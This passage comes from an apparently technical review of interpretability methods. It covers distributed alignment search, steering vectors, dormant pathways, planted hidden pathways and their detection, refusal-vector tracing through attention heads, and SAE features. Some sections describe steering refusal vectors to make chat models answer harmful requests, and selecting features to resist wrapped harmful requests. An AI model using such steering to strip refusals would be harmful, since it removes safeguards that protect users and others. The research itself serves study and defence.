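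That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we scale it back to length 1, as a swap along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. The supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 in this test. Because the network outputs a single number, only one direction is perpendicular to the null space, so both vectors reduce to the same one. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this toy network, which supports the broader criticism, although it did distinguish them in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions remain.

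Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure an intervention's effect by the change in the model's preference, because several components may contribute to the same task. On a prompt with the average preference, GPT-2 favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in the log-odds would leave about 6 to 1, which is a sizeable effect for one component. A researcher who reported only interchange-intervention accuracy would have dismissed the direction as a failed search, because it flips only 4.2% of answers when GPT-2 gets 91.6% of them right.

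The two sides disagree less than the papers' titles suggest. Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as evidence of "latent causal structure", which the network contains but may not use on ordinary inputs.

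### Harmless and harmful departures

Steered activations almost never exactly match a natural activation, meaning one that some input produces, so we need a criterion for which departures matter. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that swaps can leave the natural range even when every copied value is natural. For example, if natural states fill a disc of radius 1, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. They also found that adding a mean difference, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions and swapping with DAS all moved activations in real models away from the natural distribution.

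A departure from the states that natural inputs produce is harmless if later computation doesn't use it. For example, changing only the unused copy r in the toy network creates a state that no input produces but leaves the output the same. A harmful departure activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention.

Grant and colleagues give an example with four numbers and three hidden units:

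u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the units add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. There are two natural states for each answer. Subtracting the average B state from the average A state gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

| State | (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | (u₁, u₂, u₃) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |
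| Second A state | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | A |
| First B state | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| Second B state | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| First B state, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | A |
| Second B state, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |

Steering works in both cases, but in the first it works only through u₃, which is inactive on all four natural states, so this success is no evidence of how the network normally arrives at A. The vector came from the standard difference-of-means method at its standard strength, without any search for a direction that works.

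A departure can also be harmless in one context and harmful in another. In an extended version of this network, the first steered state gives A in most contexts but a third answer, C, in some contexts where no natural state would. Nobody can test every context, so a steering result always carries some risk that the departure is harmful in an untested one.

To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls each swapped state towards the average of natural states with the intended variable values. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. They warn that closeness doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general method for telling which departures from natural states are harmful.

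### When a part does more than the whole

Copying an entire activation involves no learning, so it is a baseline for learned swaps. In GPT-2's residual stream, swapping along the learned direction reduced the preference for the right name by 140.7%, while copying the entire activation, which contains that direction, reduced it by only 123.6%. Such results are common. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, distributed alignment search (DAS) scores a median of two to three times as high as copying the entire activation.

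Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can do more than the whole. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each entry of the state. To first order,

effect of copying the whole state = w·Δ

effect of swapping along a unit direction v = (w·v)(v·Δ)

If we divide the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output the other way. In the two-number example, Δ is (2, 0) and w is (0, 1), so the whole has an effect of 0. The direction (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of +1, and the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −1.

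The excess doesn't require a completely dormant part. If w and Δ are at an angle θ, the most effective single direction lies halfway between them, and its effect relative to the whole is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

At 45 degrees the formula gives 1.21. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last state before the output, on tasks with two possible answers, and at that angle the formula gives 3.3. So one direction can have over three times the effect of the entire state without being a better representation of anything.

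DAS tends to find such directions because of how researchers train it. The usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer even after the swap has matched the effect of copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models by training DAS from the same starting directions with different objectives. They compared the results at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the effect of replacing the input. With cross-entropy, DAS exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. With a squared-error objective that targeted the effect of replacing the input, the median distance from it was 3.0%. The model, data and starting directions were the same, so most of the excess came from the objective.

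A second feature that changes along with the target could in principle produce the same pattern by pushing the output back when someone copies the whole state. For instance, some of CausalGym's agreement tasks change both the noun and its number. But when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, the excess was about the same.

In six smaller models, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, it changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

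Much of the excess runs through attention. A learned direction can make a later position attend to a location that would otherwise receive little attention. When the researchers froze attention at its original values, 58% of the total excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. In a film review containing "I cherished it", copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had 9% of the effect of replacing the input. The learned direction had 86% of that effect, which fell to 9% with attention frozen.

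Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect alongside the effect of whole-state patching at the same location, allowing for one other location that may need to change with it. If the learned effect is larger, researchers should attribute the excess to the training objective's choice of direction and not count it as stronger evidence about the location. If only the learned effect is above zero, researchers shouldn't conclude that the network uses the location at all. In either case, they should repeat the swap with attention frozen.

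This check takes little effort and is worth doing, but it compares only the sizes of effects. In the three-unit network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. The check also assumes that a successful swap should produce the source run's answer, as in Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks. That assumption fails in the equality network, where swapping one variable changed the answer to "yes", as the algorithm required, whereas copying the whole hidden layer would have left it at "no".

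### Pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions used the wrong route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit measures a later layer's state x along a direction u and computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where the threshold b is slightly higher than any value of u·x on the test prompts. If the highest natural value is 4.0 and b is 4.2, the unit does nothing on those prompts, but a state that reaches 5.0 activates it at 0.8. Some of these units then push the model towards one of the two possible answers. By switching the pathways off and repeating an intervention, Liu and Chen could see whether its success had depended on them.

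They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. One task was to choose "he" or "she" to continue a sentence about, say, a king or a queen, and the other was to make a verb agree with its subject. They also trained DAS on models with planted pathways. For the three types of pathway that push individual neurons outside their natural ranges, more than half of the decision margin came from the planted pathways in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the gender task. For a fourth type, in which every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unnatural, the share was 6% to 25%.

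The results for verb agreement varied much more. For the same three types of pathway, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 47% and 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS appears to use whichever pathway is easier, and in GPT-2 the natural signal for agreement was strong enough to compete with the planted one.

On the gender task, two common measures of how far a changed state is from natural ones did worse than chance at detecting these false successes, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 (chance is 0.5). The successes that depended on planted pathways were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change was enough to trigger a planted pathway, while the natural mechanism often needed a larger one.

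Their own detector records the range of each later MLP neuron's activation in natural runs with the same answer, repeats the intervention while holding every neuron within its range, and measures how much of the preference for the answer disappears. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that push neurons outside their ranges, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models for combinations of neurons that each stay in range. A version that first moves the later activations towards nearby natural ones did better in most cases, but was at chance on Qwen2.5-7B's gender task.

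Liu and Chen then applied the detector to the original models. They flagged a success if holding the neurons in range removed more than the model's typical natural preference for an answer. For standard interventions, including DAS and copying whole states, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes for any model and task.

Liu and Chen also trained a restricted version of DAS that couldn't use the main directions of natural variation or the direction that ordinary DAS had found. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one main direction excluded, it succeeded 2,232 times and the detector flagged none of the successes. This suggests that the natural signal extends beyond those few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the detector flagged about 30% of successes on verb agreement, both with one main direction excluded (49 of 154) and with four excluded (47 of 155). All the flagged cases came from interventions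 at the last token. Liu and Chen treat them only as candidates, because there was no planted pathway to confirm the diagnosis and later layers may have reacted to the detector's own changes.

The low rates elsewhere may understate how often interventions succeed falsely. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of false successes when neurons left their ranges, but no more than 2.6% when only the combination of their values was unnatural. The detector also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it misses pathways through attention, where Tanyel and Ayvaz found much of the excess. Their finding that DAS exceeds whole-state patching in most locations is therefore compatible with Liu and Chen's 0.8%.

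A penalty on unnatural later activity helped in GPT-2, the only model where it was tested. On the gender task, with planted pathways that push neurons out of range, the penalty lowered the share of DAS successes that depended on those pathways from nearly 100% to under 5%. The success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not fix restricted DAS, whose remaining successes still came almost entirely through the planted pathways.

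### What can cause a behaviour and what does

A car's handbrake can stop the car, but drivers normally use the foot brake. Similarly, in the two-number example, intervening on m can change the output, so m is a cause of the output in the interventionist sense. But m never varies on natural inputs, so it doesn't explain any difference in how the network responds to them.

Reading the state doesn't solve the problem, because the coordinate along v is d/√2 on natural inputs, so a probe on v recovers d perfectly. Swapping along v also reliably changes the output. A researcher could therefore report that v is both decodable and causally effective, although the network never uses d. The probe detects v's disconnected part, while the intervention works through its dormant part.

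To claim that a direction actually causes a behaviour, researchers need evidence that natural inputs move the state along it and that this movement contributes to the output through the same later components as the intervention. Whole-state patching helps with the first requirement because it transfers only differences that the two inputs produce, but it doesn't identify which part of the state was responsible for the effect.

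Steering vectors made from averages are probably less prone to this problem than directions trained for their effect. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests, swapping along an untrained difference of means usually had nearly the same effect as copying the whole state. Liu and Chen added mean differences at up to five times their normal strength in the original models, and their detector flagged at most 0.2% of successes. But a mean difference can also open a hidden pathway, as it did in Grant and colleagues' small network, and Liu and Chen's detector would miss many such cases.

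How much the route matters depends on the claim. Someone who only wants a vector that makes a model write code may not care which route it takes, but someone who trains an edit to remove a dangerous behaviour should care a great deal. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that such an edit may suppress the behaviour through a route the network doesn't normally use for it and leave the usual route in place.

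## Tracing what a steering vector does downstream

Researchers can find which route an intervention takes by following the added vector through the components that receive it. This can also reveal what a vector means when no decoder can read it directly. In the toy network, both the logit lens and the averaged derivative missed the gate g. But looking separately at the two ReLUs that receive g shows that raising it lets x through one and blocks y at the other, so g means "return x, not y".

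### What attention heads do with a refusal vector

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced refusal vectors through three chat models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Much of their analysis concerns attention heads. A head first computes weights a₁, a₂, … that determine how much it attends to each position. It then multiplies the activation at each position by a fixed copying matrix M and adds up the results:

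head output = a₁Mh₁ + a₂Mh₂ + …

Cheng and colleagues added the same vector s at every position, which contributes a₁Ms + a₂Ms + … to this sum. The weights add to 1, so the contribution is Ms wherever the head attends. Models rescale activations before each head, but if M includes the fixed part of that rescaling, the rest only changes the length of Ms. Each head therefore turns the steering vector into another vector whose direction is the same for every prompt.

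Steering could also work by changing where the heads attend. To test this, Cheng and colleagues ran the model without steering at each step, saved its attention weights and made the steered run use them. They did the same for the content that heads copy. They also removed only the vector's direct contribution to the heads or to the MLPs. They counted steering as successful if the model refused harmless requests or answered harmful ones, depending on the vector's sign.

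| What the researchers froze or removed | Average drop in steering success |
|---|---|
| Where heads attend | 8.83 points |
| Everything steering changes in what heads copy | 64.00 points |
| Only the direct contribution Ms | 47.00 points |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to MLP inputs | 45.17 points |

Freezing where heads attend reduced the effect of steering by 3 to 15 points, depending on the model and the direction of steering. Refusal steering therefore works mostly by changing what heads copy. It depends much less on redirected attention than do the learned swaps that Tanyel and Ayvaz studied, which lost much of their excess effect when attention was frozen.

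This finding may depend on adding the vector at every position. Attention weights don't change if every position's score rises by the same amount, so a vector added at every position can redirect attention only to the extent that it raises some scores more than others. A vector added at a single position would also reach later positions only through heads that attend to that position, so attention would matter more.

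### Reading the vector through the heads

Since Ms has a fixed direction, a researcher can apply the logit lens to it instead of to s. Cheng and colleagues did this for the heads that contributed most to steering. These examples come from the top 20 tokens of each reading:

| Model and vector | Vector read directly | Vector read through one head |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trained on example responses | "disambiguazione", "httphttps", "Lähteet" | "prohibition", "forbidding", "safety" |
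| Llama, difference of means | "istan", "Raymond", "slang" | "forbidden", "prohibited", "cannot" |
| Qwen, difference of means | "illegal", "unethical", "violates" | "forbidden", "prohibited", "illegal" |

The Gemma and Llama vectors look like the unreadable function vectors in Nadaf's study, but multiplying them by a single matrix gives words that fit what they do. A researcher who had read only the original vectors would have concluded that they had no recognisable content. The Qwen vectors were readable without the multiplication.

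The examples above are among the clearest. Other heads produced mixed lists, such as one in Llama whose top tokens included "warning" and "alarming" but also "reading" and "partners". When Cheng and colleagues added up Gemma's readings from all the heads, the top tokens were again mostly fragments, though they included "sickening" and the Chinese word for "sorry". As with the toy network's gate, readings of the separate parts can be easier to interpret than their sum.

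The words might also describe the head better than they describe the vector. Suppose a head can write only along one direction b, which the lens decodes as "forbidden". Then

Ms = (k·s)b

for some fixed vector k. Any s with a positive k·s will decode as "forbidden", including about half of all random vectors. Only the size of k·s says anything about s, and the lens's ranking ignores size. Real heads can write along many directions, but one Gemma head did return words like "forbidden" for all three vectors that Cheng and colleagues tried. Another head gave words related to harm for two of the vectors but not the third, so its reading did depend on the vector. Passing random vectors through the same heads and comparing both the words and the lengths would show how much of each reading comes from the steering vector.

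The ablations support the readings only indirectly. The 47-point drop came from removing Ms in every head, whether or not it was readable there. If removing it only in the readable heads had a similar effect, the case that steering works by conveying "forbidden" would be much stronger.

One head in Gemma had the opposite effect from the rest. Its top tokens were incoherent, but reversing the sign of its output produced words related to harm, so during steering it removed content that other heads were adding, like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found in true-or-false judgements. Even a good label for the vector as a whole would leave out this opposing effect.

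### Different vectors, similar circuits

Cheng and colleagues also looked for the connections that carry the effect from the steering layer to the output. Qwen has 195,865 of these, too many to test one at a time, so they estimated each effect from gradients:

effect ≈ (sender's output with steering − its output without) · (average gradient at the receiver)

They averaged the gradient over ten steps between no steering and full steering, repeating this for each response token where the steered and unsteered models differed. Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. The remaining connections had almost no effect on their own, so they don't contain a second, independent route like the one in the network with units h₁ to h₄.

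For Gemma and Llama, they compared the difference-of-means vector with two vectors trained at the same layer, one to make the model produce example responses and the other to make it prefer a desired response over its opposite. The three vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42. Yet whenever they compared a smaller circuit for one vector with a larger circuit for another, the larger contained about 90% or more of the smaller. A circuit found with one vector also accounted for most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large accounted for less than 10%.

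This helps with the problem that steering vectors aren't unique. If several vectors produce refusal through the same later components, those components are a better candidate for the model's refusal mechanism than any one vector. But the three vectors weren't fully independent, because some of the responses used to train two of them came from a model steered with the third, the difference of means. Cheng and colleagues also studied only refusal, so some of the shared connections might matter for any vector that changes how a reply begins. Tracing a vector for an unrelated behaviour at the same layer would show which ones.

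A circuit this large is still far from a mechanistic explanation. Gemma's has 900 connections and Qwen's has 16,100. Among the most important connections, 47% to 57% lead into MLPs, which Cheng and colleagues didn't examine closely. The readable words therefore come from the better-understood part of the mechanism.

### Reasoning vectors traced layer by layer

Researchers can also train steering vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers and adjusting only the vectors. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) trained one vector for each layer this way. On school maths problems, the vectors raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same accuracy as training all its weights gave.

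They read the vectors with the logit lens and had a language model sort the top tokens into themes. Layer 17 gave words such as "correctness", and layer 30 gave "because" and "therefore". Layer 2 gave programming terms and names, including "Pelosi" and "Switzerland". They suggested that the names appear because maths problems often have named characters, but such explanations are easy to find after seeing the words. They also acknowledge that the lens omits whatever later layers do to the vector.

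Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, followed up by tracing vectors trained at one layer at a time. These are the average scores on six maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose layers run from 0 to 27:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 14.3% |
| Vector at layer 27 (last) | 29.4% |
| Vector at layer 26 | 36.9% |
| Vector at layer 14 | 40.0% |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% |
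| All weights | 43.8% |

All these scores come from sampling each token according to the model's probabilities. The untrained model scored 24.8% when it always chose the most likely token, so some of the improvement may come from making the model's choices less random.

No later layer changes the last vector, so the logit lens gives a nearly exact account of its effect. Its top token was "To". The vector mostly raised the probability of that word at the start of the answer, where it might begin a phrase like "To solve this". Sinii and colleagues then put "To" at the start of the untrained model's answers without any steering, and accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. This is an unusually good test of a reading because it uses the proposed content to predict the effect of a different intervention. Raising the probability of "To" is also a more modest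 description of what the vector does than "reasoning". In Llama the corresponding word was "Step", and the pattern was similar but weaker.

The vector at layer 26 passes through one more layer. When the researchers added it after attention, so that only the MLP and the output layer received it, it kept over half its gain. Also adding it to the content that one particular head copies recovered the rest. By the same argument as for refusal, that head contributes a fixed vector wherever it attends. A new vector trained directly between attention and the MLP did at least as well as the original. The layer-26 vector also made the model write "calculations" where it would have written "solution", and it made "To", line breaks and the start of comments in Python code more likely. In Llama, no single head accounted for what attention contributed.

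An early layer's vector caused a shift in later layers that was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained there, which suggests that it doesn't work by turning into them. By the final layer, vectors from every layer except the last produced similar shifts, with cosines of at least 0.75, while the last layer's vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with those shifts. So the vectors improve accuracy in at least two ways, which the name "reasoning vector" doesn't distinguish.

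Tracing also helped explain why vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21%, far below their neighbours. The researchers traced the problem to the rescaling at the input of layer 25. However, they could not determine how the most effective vectors, those in the middle layers, work. Each additional layer gives a vector more routes to the output, so tracing has worked best for vectors in late layers.

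### Features that carry values and features that act like pointers

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured the downstream effects of thousands of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. They removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts, calculated how the score of every possible next token changed, and checked whether these changes pointed in a consistent direction.

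They compared two kinds of feature, named after programming concepts. A value-like feature is associated with a stable fact, such as which country a city is in. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word. They sorted the features by task before measuring their effects. They took value-like features from swaps that change which country the model says a city is in, and pointer-like features from those active in at least 90% of the examples of a task that depends on the prompt.

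A feature can do the same job in every prompt and still affect different tokens in different prompts. Suppose removing a copying feature lowers only the score of "apple" in one prompt and only the score of "car" in another. The cosine between these two changes is 0. If we averaged the changes over a thousand prompts, each with a different answer, the change for each word would be a thousandth of its original size, and any decoder that relies on a fixed set of words would detect almost nothing.

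The results fit this picture reasonably well. Of the 239 pointer-like features, 3 had effects in a single direction, 3 in a few directions, and 74 had diffuse effects. The other 159 fitted none of these categories, so the comparison is based on a third of the sample. Depending on the type of SAE, between 14% and 36% of the value-like features with enough data had effects confined to a few directions. But even among these features, only 25 of 10,632 pushed the scores in one consistent direction. A feature for "France" may therefore favour different words in different sentences.

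Diffuse effects can be strong. In one task, the model had to give the label that the prompt assigned to certain trigger words. Removing nine pointer-like features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

The two kinds of feature resemble the answer and instruction vectors in the studies by Billa and Nadaf. For an instruction, it would make more sense to compare effects by the role each word plays, for example by measuring how much the right answer's score falls in each prompt. A copying feature would then look consistent even though the words differ. The two groups could also differ partly because they were selected by different methods, and Hoang and colleagues tested only one layer of one model. They suggest measuring the effects at successive layers to find where a narrow effect spreads.

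### Tracing a feature back to its input

Downstream effects don't show what made a feature active in the first place. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measure how widely a feature draws on the preceding text. They use gradients to calculate each token's share pₜ of the total influence on the feature, then compute

nonlocality = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

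Nonlocality is 0 bits if one token has all the influence and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. Features that respond to context had higher nonlocality than features that respond to particular tokens in 73% to 84% of paired comparisons.

They applied the measure to 25 features that an earlier method had selected to help a model resist harmful requests wrapped in other text. Steering with these features worked, even though most of them probably don't recognise harmful intent. Of the 25, 21 were active almost exclusively at the first token, which gave them a nonlocality of 0. The selection method had compared plain harmful requests with the same requests inside a wrapper. Only the plain requests began at the first position, so features that mark the start of the text also distinguished the two groups.

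Steering with those 21 features alone raised the share of safe responses to one type of wrapped request from 51.1% to 91.1%. A random direction of the same length raised it to 63.0%, and the four remaining features, which did respond to content, left it at 50.4%. The intervention therefore worked through features that don't respond to the content its purpose suggests. Recording where the features were active would have raised the same suspicion as the nonlocality score, because a feature at the first token has no earlier text to draw on and must score 0. Lin and colleagues can't yet fully explain why marking the start of the text makes the model safer.

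### Steering without a natural counterpart

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether later layers use a changed state as its supposed meaning requires. Suppose a model keeps a running total and has just written 3. A researcher changes the internal value to 5 but leaves the written 3 alone. If the model uses the internal value, it should write 10 when the next instruction is "double" and 6 when it is "add 1". A vector that only made "10" more likely would fail on "add 1".

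They trained seven-billion-parameter language models on a similar task, in which part of the running state depended on the order of a series of moves. They then flipped that part inside the model. When the flip should have changed the next state, the model followed the flipped value 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. With edits in random directions, the rate was about 2%. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed accordingly.

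A function vector for the first version also produced the target state in 64.3% of new examples, but only 5.7% to 13.4% of its squared length lay in the 16 directions that held the state. The two interventions would have looked much the same if judged by behaviour alone. Shih and colleagues note that later layers might still convert the function vector into the state they normally use.

They also studied two ordinary tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. In prompts with shuffled answers, they replaced the final token's activations with those from a correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer, and measured the gain. Replacing the activation at the chosen layer alone gave less than 2% of that gain, while the function vectors gave 54% in Qwen and 82% in Llama. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the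 typical difference between the two prompts' activations at that layer, and steering with vectors of that typical length did very little. In Qwen, several other structured directions also worked when they were as long as the function vector.

Steering therefore succeeded at these layers without reproducing the state that a correct prompt creates there. By Tanyel and Ayvaz's standard, this success is no evidence that the model normally stores the task there. However, the copied activation may instead have had a weak effect because later layers can still attend to the shuffled examples, which may overwrite a correct state of ordinary size but not a vector dozens of times larger. Researchers could check whether the steered activations come to resemble those from the correct prompt in later layers. If they do, the vector may start the usual process in an unusual way. Shih and colleagues chose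 both settings because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how often steering succeeds without reproducing the normal state.

Tracing can be difficult even when the algorithm is known and the state is simple. In the first version of the task with moves, the edit needed only one direction, and cutting a single attention link at layer 22 removed 94% of its effect. In the second version, the edit needed two directions. No single component accounted for more than 24% of its effect, and a route of four attention links accounted for about 69%.
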